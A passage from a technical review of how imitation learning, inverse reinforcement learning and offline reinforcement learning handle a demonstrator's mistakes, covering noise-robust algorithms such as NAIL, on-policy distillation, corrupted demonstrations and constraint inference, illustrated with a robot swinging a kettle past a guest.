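The number κ limits how strongly the noise can favor an action that the compared policies rarely take, and it equals 1 if those policies are deterministic. The middle factor matters most because it multiplies the number of recordings the learner needs and grows exponentially with the horizon.

The proof works backwards from the last decision, one step at a time. At any decision, two policies can differ in what they do now, and their runs can also differ later, after an action that both might take. Noise can shrink the immediate difference by a factor of about (1 − η)². It can shrink the later differences by a further factor of 1 − η, because a noisy action may take the run off the path it would otherwise have followed before those differences appear. Each step back adds another factor of 1 − η, so a difference that would be obvious in clean runs can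 shrink by roughly (1 − η)^(H+2) in noisy ones.

Sriraman and colleagues also construct a task in which this happens. The task is a corridor of H states. The right action leads to the next state, and any other action leads to a dead end, where all policies behave alike. Two candidate policies agree everywhere except in the last state, where one turns left and the other turns right. A single run without noise would show which one is π*. But any error caused by noise before the last state leads to the dead end, so the noisy demonstrator reaches the last state with probability only (1 − η)^(H−1). The distance between the two candidates' noisy runs is at most (1 − η)^(H+1), so any method that has only the recordings needs on the order of (1 − η)^−(H+1) of them to choose correctly. With 1% noise and 1,000 decisions, the demonstrator reaches the last state about once in 23,000 runs.

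For small η, the factor (1 − η)^−H is close to e^(ηH), where ηH is the average number of noisy steps per run. The noise therefore starts to matter near η = 1/H, or one noisy step per run on average, where the factor is about 2.7. The factor stays close to 1 when η is well below 1/H. Above 1/H, each additional noisy step per run multiplies the amount of data needed by about another 2.7.

| Noise rate η | H = 100 | H = 1,000 | H = 10,000 |
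|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 |
| 1% | 2.8 | about 24,000 | about 5 × 10^43 |
| 5% | about 190 | about 2 × 10^22 | more than 10^222 |

The entries are values of (1 − η)^−(H+2). For the operator whose thumb slips once in 1,000 decisions, the factor is 1.22 in a task of 200 decisions, so the slips would raise the number of recordings needed by about a fifth. At the same error rate, the factor for a task of 10,000 decisions is about 22,000, which would make the task impractical to learn in the worst case.

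This is consistent with the finding that greedy choice removes slips, because greedy choice only works in states the demonstrator has visited. In the corridor, the right action is by far the most common one in every state, so a majority vote would settle each decision after a few visits. But the slips also keep the demonstrator from reaching the later states. In 1,000 recordings at 1% noise, the demonstrator would most likely never reach the last state.

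The corridor is a worst case because every slip is fatal and the only informative decision comes at the very end. An operator whose thumb slips usually corrects the arm and finishes the run, so the recording still covers the later states and also includes an example of recovery. Long calculations are more like the corridor, because one wrong number near the start can spoil everything after it.

### Asking about the learner's own states

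The exponential dependence disappears if the learner can run its own policy and ask the noisy demonstrator what to do in each state it reaches. The demonstrator still gives wrong answers sometimes, but the learner doesn't act on them during the run, so they don't affect which states it reaches. In the corridor, a learner that has worked out the early steps reaches the last state every time and can ask there. With 20% noise, the answer is right 90% of the time, so a few dozen questions are enough to identify the right action.

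Sriraman and colleagues express this by comparing, in the states that the learner visits, the noisy demonstrator's answers with those of the learner's policy after adding the same noise to it. The distance between the clean runs is at most a constant times (1 + ηκ)/(1 − η)² times the distance between the two sets of answers. H no longer appears in this bound, and at 1% noise 1/(1 − η)² is about 1.02. If the noise can strongly favor actions that the clean policies rarely take, so that no limit κ exists, a factor of √H returns, but not an exponential one.

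They turn this into an algorithm called NAIL, for Noise-robust Aggregation for Imitation Learning:

1. Give every candidate policy in Π the same weight.
2. Run the weighted mixture of the candidates for one episode.
3. Ask the noisy demonstrator for an action in each state visited.
4. Take the probabilities that a candidate's noisy version gave to the demonstrator's answers, multiply them together, and raise the product to the power 1/H. Multiply the candidate's weight by the result, then rescale all the weights to sum to one.
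5. Repeat for n rounds and return the mixture from a randomly chosen round.

Step 4 reduces the weight of candidates that fit the answers badly. The next run uses the new mixture, so the questions are always about states that the current learner reaches. The expected distance from the clean policy is at most on the order of H/(1 − η) × √(ln|Π|/n). The number of rounds needed therefore grows with H², so episodes ten times longer need about a hundred times as many rounds.

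An exponential guarantee can still be better than an H² one, partly because NAIL's bound shrinks only as 1/√n, compared with 1/n for learning from the recordings. With 1% noise, deterministic policies and a target distance of 0.1, NAIL needs fewer runs than the offline method only in episodes longer than about 1,700 decisions, ignoring constants. Sriraman and colleagues describe NAIL as a theoretical algorithm built for the worst case. They also give a method that avoids the H factor when κ limits the noise, but the data it needs grow in proportion to the number of candidate policies rather than its logarithm, which is impractical for neural networks.

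Engineers already do something similar with language models, called on-policy distillation. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) explains that in conventional distillation, the student model learns from a fixed collection of texts, often written by the teacher. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text, and the teacher gives probabilities for the next word at each point. Training then moves the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's.

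The theorem suggests that the student should generate its training texts the same way it will generate text after deployment. If it is meant to give one correct answer, that usually means greedy decoding. Standard on-policy distillation samples from the student instead, so the student's own random errors lead to some of the states in which it queries the teacher.

All of this assumes that the demonstrator errs as rarely in the learner's states as in its own, which looks doubtful for language models. *O²PD* (2026) tested a teacher that solved 85.8% of a set of mathematics problems by itself and a student that solved 73.8%. The teacher was less accurate when it continued solutions the student had begun, and its accuracy fell further the more the student had written. To address this, *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) first trains the teacher to reach correct answers from the student's unfinished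 solutions, and reports better students on average than with standard on-policy distillation. Human demonstrators also have limited time for questions, which is one reason to build cautious imitators that ask for help only when unsure.

### When nobody knows the noise

In practice the learner doesn't know η and ν, and then even unlimited data may not reveal the clean policy. Suppose an operator takes the careful path 90% of the time and the dangerous one 10% of the time. The operator may always intend to be careful but slip in 10% of cases, may deliberately take the dangerous path about 5.3% of the time and slip onto it in 5% of cases, or may never slip and take the dangerous path 10% of the time out of habit. All three explanations predict the same recordings and the same answers to questions.

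Sriraman and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the clean policy is deterministic. The only remaining explanation is then that the operator always means to be careful. They also assume that the noise is smooth, assigning probability at most ρ to any one action, and that η is at most a known bound α. The right action then appears with probability at least 1 − α, and each wrong action with probability at most αρ. If α(1 + ρ) is below 1, the right action is always the most common.

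These conditions can allow a lot of noise if it is spread across many wrong actions. With α = 60% and ρ = 10%, the right action might appear only 40% of the time, but no single wrong action would appear more than 6% of the time. If the noise always produces the same wrong action, ρ is 100% and the noise rate has to stay below 50%. The kettle swing exceeds that limit at 62.5%, so a learner relying on these assumptions would mistake the swing for the clean policy.

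Under these assumptions, a variant called NAILGUN needs neither η nor ν, and its mistake bound again does not depend on the horizon. It runs the greedy version of its weighted mixture. Each time an answer agrees with a candidate policy, it multiplies that candidate's weight by √((1 − α)/(αρ)). Whenever the learner's run contains a mistake, at least half of the total weight must have been on candidates that would go wrong somewhere in that run. On average, the update shrinks the weight of such candidates relative to the right one by a constant factor, so only a limited number of these rounds can occur before the right candidate dominates. With α = 20%, ρ = 10% and a million candidates, the proof gives an average of at most about 49 rounds containing any mistake over the whole of training.

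### Tests on addition and school mathematics

To test the theory, Sriraman and colleagues trained a small transformer to add 31 numbers modulo 7, writing down the running total after each one. Their noisy teacher had probability η of replacing each total with a random digit. After its first wrong total, every later total was random too. At η = 20%, only about 9,000 of the 3 million solutions used for training (about 0.3%) were free of errors.

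With a perfect teacher, most methods learned the task and plain cloning learned fastest, as Foster's theorem suggests. With the noisy teacher, cloning and standard on-policy distillation learned nothing useful from 3 million examples. Two practical versions of NAIL, which train by gradient descent on solutions that the student writes by greedy decoding, reached perfect accuracy. The two versions minimize KL divergence in different directions, but in this task the direction mattered much less than who wrote the solutions and how.

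Standard on-policy distillation failed even though it also queries the teacher on the student's own work, so such queries aren't enough by themselves. Its students sampled their digits at temperature 1, so they often made an error early on, and after that the teacher's feedback was random by design. The NAIL versions could still solve the task when they sampled at low temperatures, but higher temperatures hurt them badly. The teacher's design favors the theory, since real teachers seldom become completely useless after one mistake. Sriraman and colleagues call this design a pessimistic starting point.

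In an appendix, they varied the number of digits from 3 to 31 and the noise rate from 0 to 20%. The NAIL versions stayed reliable at almost all settings. Cloning got worse once the solutions were long and noisy enough for most to contain an error, which fits the danger line. At 5% noise, about 88% of three-digit solutions are error-free, but only 26% of 31-digit solutions are. But in some intermediate settings, cloning learned faster from a slightly noisy teacher than from a perfect one. They suggest that occasional errors expose the learner to states that a perfect teacher never enters. Other researchers have deliberately added noise to demonstrations to produce this effect. The exponential bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't rule this out.

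The other experiment used GSM8K, a set of school math word problems. The teacher was a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, and the student was a 270-million-parameter version. The student solved 9.09% of the problems before training. The "clean" demonstrator was the teacher sampled at temperature 1, which solved 59.89%. At temperature 4, the teacher solved none and often wrote strings of random characters.

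With the clean teacher, every on-policy method beat cloning by a wide margin, and the best reached about 40%. This doesn't contradict Foster's theorem, because the theorem assumes that the student can represent its teacher's policy exactly, and a small student probably can't. With the noisy teacher, cloning left the student worse than before training, and standard on-policy distillation also failed. NAIL raised the student above its starting point, but the team writes in the main text that only one of the two versions worked, and in the appendix that both did. Any improvement is striking, since the noisy teacher never gets an answer right. Even at temperature 4, the teacher's next-word probabilities contain some information, and greedy student text gives the teacher a sensible place to start from.

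### Corrupted records

An earlier result for fixed recordings looks much more favorable. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) starts from state-action pairs recorded from a good demonstrator. An adversary then picks any fixed share c of the pairs, below one half, and changes them at will. The learner doesn't know which pairs have changed and can't ask anyone.

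The method replaces the average loss with a median of means. It splits the pairs at random into batches of at most 1/(3c) pairs, where c is the fraction that are corrupt, and takes the median of the batches' average losses. If 10% of 60,000 pairs are corrupt, batches of three make 20,000 batches, and the 6,000 corrupt pairs can spoil at most 6,000 of them. Because most batches are clean, the median can't be extreme, however much the corrupt pairs were changed. For the theorem, the method uses this median to compare each candidate policy with its rivals, and chooses the candidate that does best against its strongest rival.

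Liu and colleagues prove that the squared difference between the learned action probabilities and the demonstrator's, averaged over the demonstrator's states, is at most on the order of ln(|Π|/δ)/N plus a remainder, where N is the number of state-action pairs, not runs. The first term is the same as for cloning from clean data. Part of the remainder is proportional to c, and more data can't remove that part.

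In tests on four simulated walking robots, with up to 20% of the recorded actions replaced by extreme or random values, the method nearly matched the original demonstrator throughout, while ordinary cloning failed badly. At 15% corruption, ordinary cloning didn't recover even when the number of pairs rose from 5,000 to 80,000.

Sriraman's team shows that 1% noise can multiply the data needed by 24,000, while Liu's team tolerates 20% corruption with hardly any loss. The results differ mainly because the errors enter at different points. In Liu's model, an adversary alters the records after the good demonstrator has finished its runs, so the original pairs still come from all the states along the correct path. In Sriraman's model, the demonstrator carries out the wrong action and has to continue from wherever it leads. Liu's model fits a mislabeled log or a faulty sensor, while Sriraman's fits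 a thumb slip that moves the robot's arm or a wrong number that a language model writes and then reasons from.

The two teams' guarantees also differ, because Sriraman's learner must get arbitrarily close to the clean policy as the data grow, while Liu's may keep an error that depends on c. That error can be serious in a long episode. It adds about H²√c to Liu's bound on lost reward. With H = 100 decisions worth a point each and c = 1%, this is 1,000 points, ten times the total reward available. Ignoring constants, the bound is useful only if c is below 1/H², or 0.01% in this example. The walking robots did far better than the bound guarantees, and Liu and colleagues suggest that compounding errors may matter less in those environments.

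The 1/H threshold also appears in Liu's model. In episodes of 100 decisions, each decision supplies 1% of the pairs, so an adversary who can change 1% of the pairs can rewrite one chosen decision in every episode. No amount of data would then reveal what the demonstrator did there. Less corruption would be enough in the kettle data, because the decision with a seated guest accounts for only 8 of the 200,000 pairs. A policy that always gets that decision wrong adds at most 0.004 percentage points to the error averaged over all the demonstrator's states.

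## How inverse reinforcement learning interprets a mistake

Inverse reinforcement learning treats a recorded mistake as evidence about what the demonstrator values, so the mistake can change the learner's behavior even in situations where no demonstrator made it.

### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe each state by features, which are numbers between 0 and 1, such as one that records whether a car has just hit another. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of these features, with unknown weights w. A policy's feature expectations, μ, are the average totals of each feature it collects, with later steps counting slightly less. Its expected reward is w·μ, so two policies with the same μ have the same expected reward whatever the weights are. If their feature expectations are instead within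 a distance ε of each other, their expected rewards differ by at most ε, provided the absolute values of the weights add up to no more than 1.

The learner doesn't need the true reward weights. It starts with any policy and looks for weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin. It then computes the best policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and searches again, until no weights give the demonstrator a margin above ε.

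Suppose a feature is 1 if a run contains a dangerous kettle swing and 0 otherwise. If a share p of the demonstrations contain such a swing, the feature's average is p, and a policy that matches that average will swing the kettle dangerously in about the same share of its own runs.

The learner may reach this rate by mixing policies. Each policy in the collection is the best one for some set of weights, so in a given situation it will usually swing the kettle either always or never. To match a rate in between, Abbeel and Ng's learner draws one policy at random at the start of each run and follows it to the end. With a guest at the table, in five runs out of eight it could use a policy that always swings the kettle, and in the other three a policy that never does. Engineers can also inspect the collection and choose a single policy, which may then make the mistake either every time or never.

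Abbeel and Ng tried the method in a highway simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of several styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the learner inferred weights for 15 features. Abbeel and Ng then chose a policy by inspection.

| Style demonstrated | Teacher's time in collision | Learner's time in collision | Inferred weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid other cars | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
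| Hit as many cars as possible | 11.67% | 13.32% | +0.234 |
| Drive off the road on the right, return to hit cars | 6.00% | 5.69% | +0.108 |
| Stay in the middle lane, ignore other cars | 6.00% | 5.42% | +0.009 |

The last two teachers collided equally often, and both learners nearly matched their rate. But the inferred weights make collisions a goal for one driver and almost irrelevant for the other, whose weight on the middle lane was 0.813. Abbeel and Ng's theory guarantees only performance, not the weights. If engineers reused the two rewards on a different road, the resulting drivers might behave very differently.

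Feature matching can only match what the features measure. If no feature records how close the kettle comes to a face, the learner can match every feature average and still swing the kettle near a face with any frequency. Osa and colleagues add that many policies can share the same feature expectations. If a feature records fast swings but not who is nearby, the learner could match the demonstrator's average while making all its fast swings in an empty kitchen.

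Abbeel and Ng also prove how many demonstrations, m, are enough to perform within ε of the demonstrator with probability at least 1 − δ:

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² × ln(2k/δ)

The discount γ is a factor just below 1 that reduces the weight of each successive step, and ε(1 − γ) is the permitted loss as a share of the largest possible total reward. With 15 features, a permitted loss of 5% and 95% confidence, about 77,000 runs are enough. Unlike the bounds for cloning from a table, the formula doesn't include the number of states. In tests on a simulated grid, the learner approached the expert's performance after a few runs.

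As in the bounds for cloning, the learner is measured against the demonstrator, including the demonstrator's mistakes. The tolerance allowed in matching the demonstrator's averages can also be too wide to constrain a rare event. If the operator swings the kettle in 0.5% of runs and the learner matches that average to within 5 percentage points, the learner could swing it in anywhere from 0% to 5.5% of runs.

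### From frequency to value

Nobody always takes the best action, so real demonstrations rarely look optimal under any sensible reward. Most methods therefore assume that the demonstrator takes better actions more often than worse ones. Ramachandran and Amir's *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies the Boltzmann model to single actions, making an action's probability proportional to e^(βQ). Q is the total reward the demonstrator can expect from taking the action and then behaving optimally, and β measures how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions. Choices are random at β = 0 and almost always optimal at very high β.

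Ramachandran and Amir start with a prior probability for every possible reward and update it with each recorded action. They then choose the policy that is optimal for the average of the rewards, weighted by their updated probabilities. They tested the method on two imperfect demonstrators, a program that had stopped learning before it reached the optimal policy and one that planned only a limited number of steps ahead. It recovered the true rewards more accurately than an earlier algorithm that assumed optimal behavior.

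Suppose a decision offers a safe action and a mistaken one, and the safe action is worth Δ more. The model then gives the mistake a probability of 1/(1 + e^(βΔ)). If the demonstrator made the mistake k times in n choices, the best-fitting Δ makes this probability equal to k/n:

Δ = ln((n − k)/k)/β

| Recorded mistakes | Inferred advantage of the safe action |
|---|---|
| 5 in 8 | −0.5/β |
| 1 in 10 | 2.2/β |
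| 1 in 100 | 4.6/β |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2/β |
| none | no upper limit, except from the prior |

The formula does not account for a mistake's consequences. One mistake in 100 limits the inferred gap to 4.6/β whether it spills a drop of tea or scalds a guest. Ten times as many safe choices for each mistake raise that limit by only 2.3/β. The operator swung the kettle past a guest five times in eight, which gives a negative gap, so the learner infers that the operator prefers to do this.

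*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the same exponential rule to whole paths. It uses the distribution over paths that has the highest entropy among those matching the demonstrator's average features, meaning the one that favors particular paths as little as possible. A learner that samples paths from this distribution also makes the mistake at about the demonstrator's rate, if a feature records the mistake.

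How bad a mistake looks depends on whether the model assigns probabilities to individual actions or to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. The path model gives each route a probability of one third. The action model gives the separate route a probability of one half, because the driver first chooses between two roads of equal value. If a driver took the separate route a third of the time, the path model would assign all three routes the same value, while the action model would assign the separate route a value lower by ln 2/β, or about 0.7/β.

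### Trading away an understated harm

If a demonstrator erred once in 100 choices at a decision, the safe action has the higher inferred value, so a robot optimized for the inferred reward always takes it. The robot does as well there as a greedy clone and better than a clone that samples its actions. But inverse reinforcement learning also infers a numerical value for the harm, which the robot can weigh against other things.

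Suppose the operator swings the kettle past a guest's face in 1% of cases, when the swing saves no time. When choosing between two harmless routes, the operator takes the one that is two seconds faster in 99% of cases. Both records imply a reward gap of 4.6/β, so whatever the value of β, the learner infers that endangering a guest is as bad as a two-second delay. If the furniture is then moved so that the safe route takes five seconds longer than the route past the guest's face, a robot that optimizes the inferred reward will swing the kettle past the guest every time.

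The operator may really consider a near miss worse than a minute's delay, but under this model, someone with that preference would make the mistake only about once in 10^60 choices. Because the model has no separate category for slips, it fits the 1% mistake rate by assigning a small harm to the near miss.

Recordings of the operator making the right trade-off would help. If the operator also refused a five-second shortcut past a face in 99 cases out of 100, the model would estimate the harm as equivalent to about seven seconds: five for the time given up and two more because the operator refused so consistently. The robot would then take the safe route in the rearranged kitchen, though it would still swing the kettle past a face to save ten seconds.

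### Rules that one violation can erase

People treat some harms as forbidden no matter what they would gain, and a finite penalty can't represent that. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) start from a known reward, such as one for reaching a goal quickly, and look for the prohibitions that best explain the demonstrator's detours.

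Their method uses Ziebart's path model. Before a rule is added, the runs that would break it have total probability q. Adding the rule reduces their probability to zero and makes every other run 1/(1 − q) times as likely. If q is 10%, then 100 demonstrations that all respect the rule are about 38,000 times as likely with the rule as without it. The algorithm adds one rule at a time, choosing the one that excludes the most probability, and stops when the next rule barely improves the fit.

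In one test, the algorithm learned a reward from people crossing an empty space, then observed 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle placed there. It correctly inferred a barrier in the middle but also wrongly marked three other squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a true ban on one diagonal move because demonstrators would hardly ever have had reason to use that move, so its absence provided almost no evidence that it was forbidden.

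A single violation makes the demonstrations impossible under the rule, so the algorithm discards the rule however many clean runs there are. If each run has a 1% chance of breaking the rule, the chance that the rule survives is 37% with 100 runs and about 0.004% with 1,000. Collecting more data of the same quality therefore makes the learner less likely to find the rule.

Scobee and Sastry note that the algorithm may then learn a less restrictive set of rules. In the kitchen, those rules might forbid all the space around a guest's head except the kettle's path. If the known reward favors speed and that path is the fastest, the optimized robot would take it every time, even if the operator took it only once in 1,000 runs.

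Scobee and Sastry leave tolerance for occasional violations to future work. One simple approach is to assume that 1% of runs are unreliable and ignore the rule. With q at 10%, each clean run makes the rule 1.11 times as likely, and each violation makes it 100 times less likely. In 100 runs, the evidence still favors the rule after two violations but not after three. With much more data, it favors the rule if fewer than about 2.2% of runs break it, so the result again depends on the mistake's rate rather than its count. Replacing the ban with a finite penalty would also avoid the problem, but the penalty would have the same kind of logarithmic limit as in the Boltzmann example.

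Constraints are also harder to infer when an operator can break a rule by chance. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) extends the method to systems with random outcomes and estimates the demonstrator's tolerance for risk along with the constraint.

### Mistake or preference?

Inverse reinforcement learning methods assume something about how a demonstrator's behavior relates to their aims. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observed behavior can determine this relationship on its own. They model a person as a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions, including the person's biases and errors. The learner observes only the resulting policy.

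For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. The operator who sometimes swings a kettle past a guest's face could be:

- a careful person who sometimes errs;
- a person who likes doing exactly this and never errs;
- a person who wants to scald guests and is bad at it;
- a person with no preferences who simply moves this way.

Watching the operator in more kitchens doesn't help, because each explanation can fit the new behavior too. This problem is harder than identifying a clean policy behind noise, because even someone who knew the complete policy couldn't tell which parts of it were mistakes.

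Scientists usually deal with this kind of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A reward that gives a point for doing whatever the person did, combined with a planner that maximizes the immediate reward, takes hardly any more code than the policy itself. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing, so the explanation that a person wants something and pursues it well is about as simple as the explanation that they want the opposite and consistently act against it. A realistic account of human biases would need much more code. This last claim is argued informally rather than proved, but it's hard to dispute given how much psychologists have had to discover about bias.

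Armstrong and Mindermann think the problem may still be solvable. People often agree about when someone has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would let a machine learn the rest from data.

The Boltzmann model already assumes that people take better actions more often. This assumption rules out the interpretation that the demonstrator wants to scald someone, and it correctly treats a slip that happens 1% of the time as a mistake. It fails when people err systematically, because the mistake can then be the more common action, as in the example of the kettle and a seated guest.

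Researchers have also tried to build or learn better models of the demonstrator, and Skalse and Abate (2024) review these attempts in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some models include known human tendencies, such as risk aversion or a bias towards immediate rewards. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues learned the model of behavior and the reward in separate steps but ran into serious practical difficulties. Lawrence Chan and colleagues found in 2021 that a wrong model can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrink as the model improves.

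### How wrong the model can be

The learner's model of the demonstrator doesn't have to be exact to handle slips. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann model leads to the correct optimal policies if, in each state, the demonstrator takes every action at least occasionally and the best one most often. The frequencies don't otherwise have to follow the exponential rule, and the learner can assume the wrong β. If the model instead assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, any departure from that assumption removes this guarantee.

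The theorem assumes unlimited data and a learner that knows the discount factor and where every action leads. It also covers only the optimal policies. To rank all policies correctly, including the merely acceptable ones, the learner needs a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann rule exactly, for some β. None of the standard models can guarantee the right optimal policies if the consequences of actions change, for example when someone moves the furniture.

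Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that small errors in the model can have large effects. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies identically, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. If the observed action frequencies can be even slightly wrong, the Boltzmann model doesn't guarantee a distance below 1 between the inferred and true rewards. For example, if a demonstrator is almost indifferent and takes the safe action 50.01% of the time, a tiny error in the frequencies is enough to reverse the inferred preference. If the learner is slightly wrong about the discount or about where actions lead, a distance below 0.5 isn't guaranteed. In 2022, they had expected nearly correct values to give similar rankings.

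These are worst cases over all possible rewards. A demonstrator who errs in 1% of cases is far from indifferent at that decision, so small errors in the frequencies won't reverse the preference. Skalse and Abate also note that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of the failures, and that imitation doesn't require the true reward as long as the resulting behavior is good. Their results matter most when engineers want to know what a person values or to reuse a reward in a new setting. For these uses, they suggest checking learned rewards carefully and combining demonstrations with other kinds of data.

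### Telling the learner which behavior was bad

A modest remedy is to assume that mistakes are rare. *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise* (Zheng, Liu and Ni, 2014) gives each recorded action its own unknown reliability, assumes that nearly all actions are reliable, and estimates the reliabilities together with the reward. If one swing conflicts with everything else the operator did, the algorithm can mark it as unreliable instead of lowering its estimate of the harm. It can't do this for a habit, such as five swings in eight, because a habit looks like normal behavior.

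People can also label failed demonstrations to show the learner what to avoid. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure*, look for a policy whose average features match those of the successful demonstrations and differ from those of the failed ones. But the labeler has to recognize the failures. The five kettle runs delivered the tea, so a labeler who only checks whether the tea arrived would count them as successes.

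Ranking demonstrations requires less precise judgment. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) presents T-REX, which learns a reward function from demonstrations ranked from worst to best. T-REX trains the function to give better runs higher total rewards. It models the probability that one run ranks above another as e^A/(e^A + e^B), where A is the first run's total reward and B is the second's. Because the reward function is fitted to the differences between better and worse runs, it can capture an aim that no demonstrator fully achieved, and optimizing it can produce a policy better than any of the demonstrations.

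With rankings, the inferred harm no longer depends on how often the demonstrator made the mistake. If people always rank a run with a swing below an otherwise identical run without one, the fitted penalty can keep growing, even if the data contain only a few swings. If they get one comparison in 100 wrong, the penalty is again limited to 4.6, this time by the rankers' error rate. If they rank runs by speed, runs with dangerous swings may rank highest.

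*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, a follow-up by Brown, Goo and Niekum, introduces D-REX, which creates the rankings without human help. D-REX clones the demonstrator, runs the clone with increasing amounts of random action, and ranks the less random runs higher. This is reasonable for an operator whose only faults are slips, because extra slips make the work worse. With a guest at the table, however, the undisturbed clone swings the kettle five times in eight, and adding more random action disrupts the swing along with everything else. The runs that D-REX ranks highest would therefore contain the largest number of deliberate swings.

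## How offline reinforcement learning can promote a rare action

An offline reinforcement learner maximizes recorded reward, so how often the demonstrator took an action matters mainly because the learner needs enough examples to estimate the action's value. The learner can therefore learn to make a mistake every time, even if the demonstrator made it only five times in 1,000.

### Why the learner has to stay close to the data

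For each action a in each state s, the learner estimates a value, Q(s, a), the expected total reward if it acts optimally afterwards. In Q-learning, the standard method, it starts with rough estimates and repeatedly moves each one towards a target:

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the state that came next, and γ is the discount factor. The maximum covers every action a′ available in that next state, including actions the demonstrator never tried there. A neural network outputs values for those actions too, but nothing in the data corrects those values.

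Suppose one recorded action is worth 1.0 and ten untried actions are each worth 0.8, but the network's estimates for the untried ones have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 1.26, and nearly 95% of the time at least one of them exceeds 1.0. The learner will usually pick a worse action because the network happens to overestimate its value.

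An online learner would try the action, receive 0.8 and lower its estimate. An offline learner never gets that feedback, and the inflated value also enters the target for the action that led to this state. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar et al., 2019) shows that the error in an estimate is at most the error from the latest update plus γ times the worst error at the next state. If every update adds an error of δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ when γ is 0.99. Kumar and colleagues trained a standard algorithm on recordings of an expert policy controlling a simulated running robot. The estimated values became very large while the robot's actual returns were negative, and more recordings didn't fix this.

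A learner that trusts its estimates completely can drift far from the original trained policy. In one test in *When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026), a policy that always took the highest-valued action chose, in 99.86% of cases, an action to which the original policy gave a probability below 0.1%.

### Limiting the actions or limiting their frequencies

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is to allow only actions that the demonstrator takes reasonably often. If β(a|s) is the demonstrator's probability of taking action a in state s, the learner must give an action zero probability whenever β(a|s) is below a threshold ε. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Supported Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the same idea as a supported backup, which restricts the maximum in the target:

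target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over actions with β(a′|s′) > ε

After training, the learner takes the highest-valued action that passes the threshold ε. It therefore chooses an action just above ε over one that the demonstrator took 99% of the time if the rarer action has a higher value.

Kumar and colleagues bound the learner's loss by the sum of two terms, and choosing ε means trading one against the other. The first term grows as the permitted policies move away from the data, where value estimates are worse, and the second grows as the rule excludes good actions. A lower ε lets the learner reach states that the demonstrator rarely visited, and the guarantee weakens in proportion to the rarity of the least-visited state.

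Many other methods constrain the whole distribution, penalizing the learner for taking actions at different rates from the demonstrator. Kumar and colleagues object that if the demonstrator acted almost at random, a learner constrained this way will too, even when the data are good enough to learn a strong policy. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that such a learner can remain far from optimal when the demonstrator is poor overall, even if the dataset contains the best behavior.

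*Policy Constraint by Only Support Constraint for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem on a small grid with a single path to the goal. The demonstrator takes the correct step less often as it approaches the goal. After training on a million recorded steps, a learner with a distribution constraint also became less likely to take the correct step near the goal. Wu and colleagues' practical algorithm, SPOT, did well where correct steps were common but failed where they were rare. The supported backup treats all permitted actions alike, but SPOT approximates it with a penalty that grows as an action gets rarer.

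Gao and colleagues' own method applies no penalty to actions above the threshold ε and a fixed penalty to actions below it. This is closer to the original rule but makes the method sensitive to errors in estimating β, because a small error near ε switches the whole penalty on or off.

*Offline RL with Realistic Datasets* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) points out that the right strength for a distribution constraint varies between states. Nearly all drivers stop at a red light, so a learner should copy them closely there. When merging onto a highway, some drivers merge quickly and safely while others hesitate or merge dangerously, so the learner should be free to choose. In a simulated maze, the demonstrators moved consistently through narrow hallways and wandered in wide rooms. Learners with a strong constraint wandered in the rooms too, and learners with a weak one hit the hallway walls.

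Their method, ReDS, trains a second policy to find actions that the demonstrator takes often but that have low estimated value, and pushes the values of those actions down further. Where the demonstrator's behavior varies, the learner can then concentrate on the best of the recorded options. ReDS reached the goal in 80% of runs in the maze. On two harder navigation tasks with noisy demonstrations, it scored 73 and 53, against 55 and 42 for the same algorithm without reweighting. When the demonstrators had a systematic bias towards certain routes, it scored 74 and 45, against 73 and 50, so it was no better overall. BEAR, the practical algorithm that Kumar and colleagues built on the support rule, scored zero on all four tasks.

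Singh and colleagues want a policy as good as the best human in each situation, but the learner uses the recorded reward to determine which human is best. If that reward favors speed, the learner may merge like the most aggressive driver in the dataset. The method also constrains the learner least where demonstrators disagree, which is probably where many of the dangerous options are.

### A shortcut taken five times in 1,000

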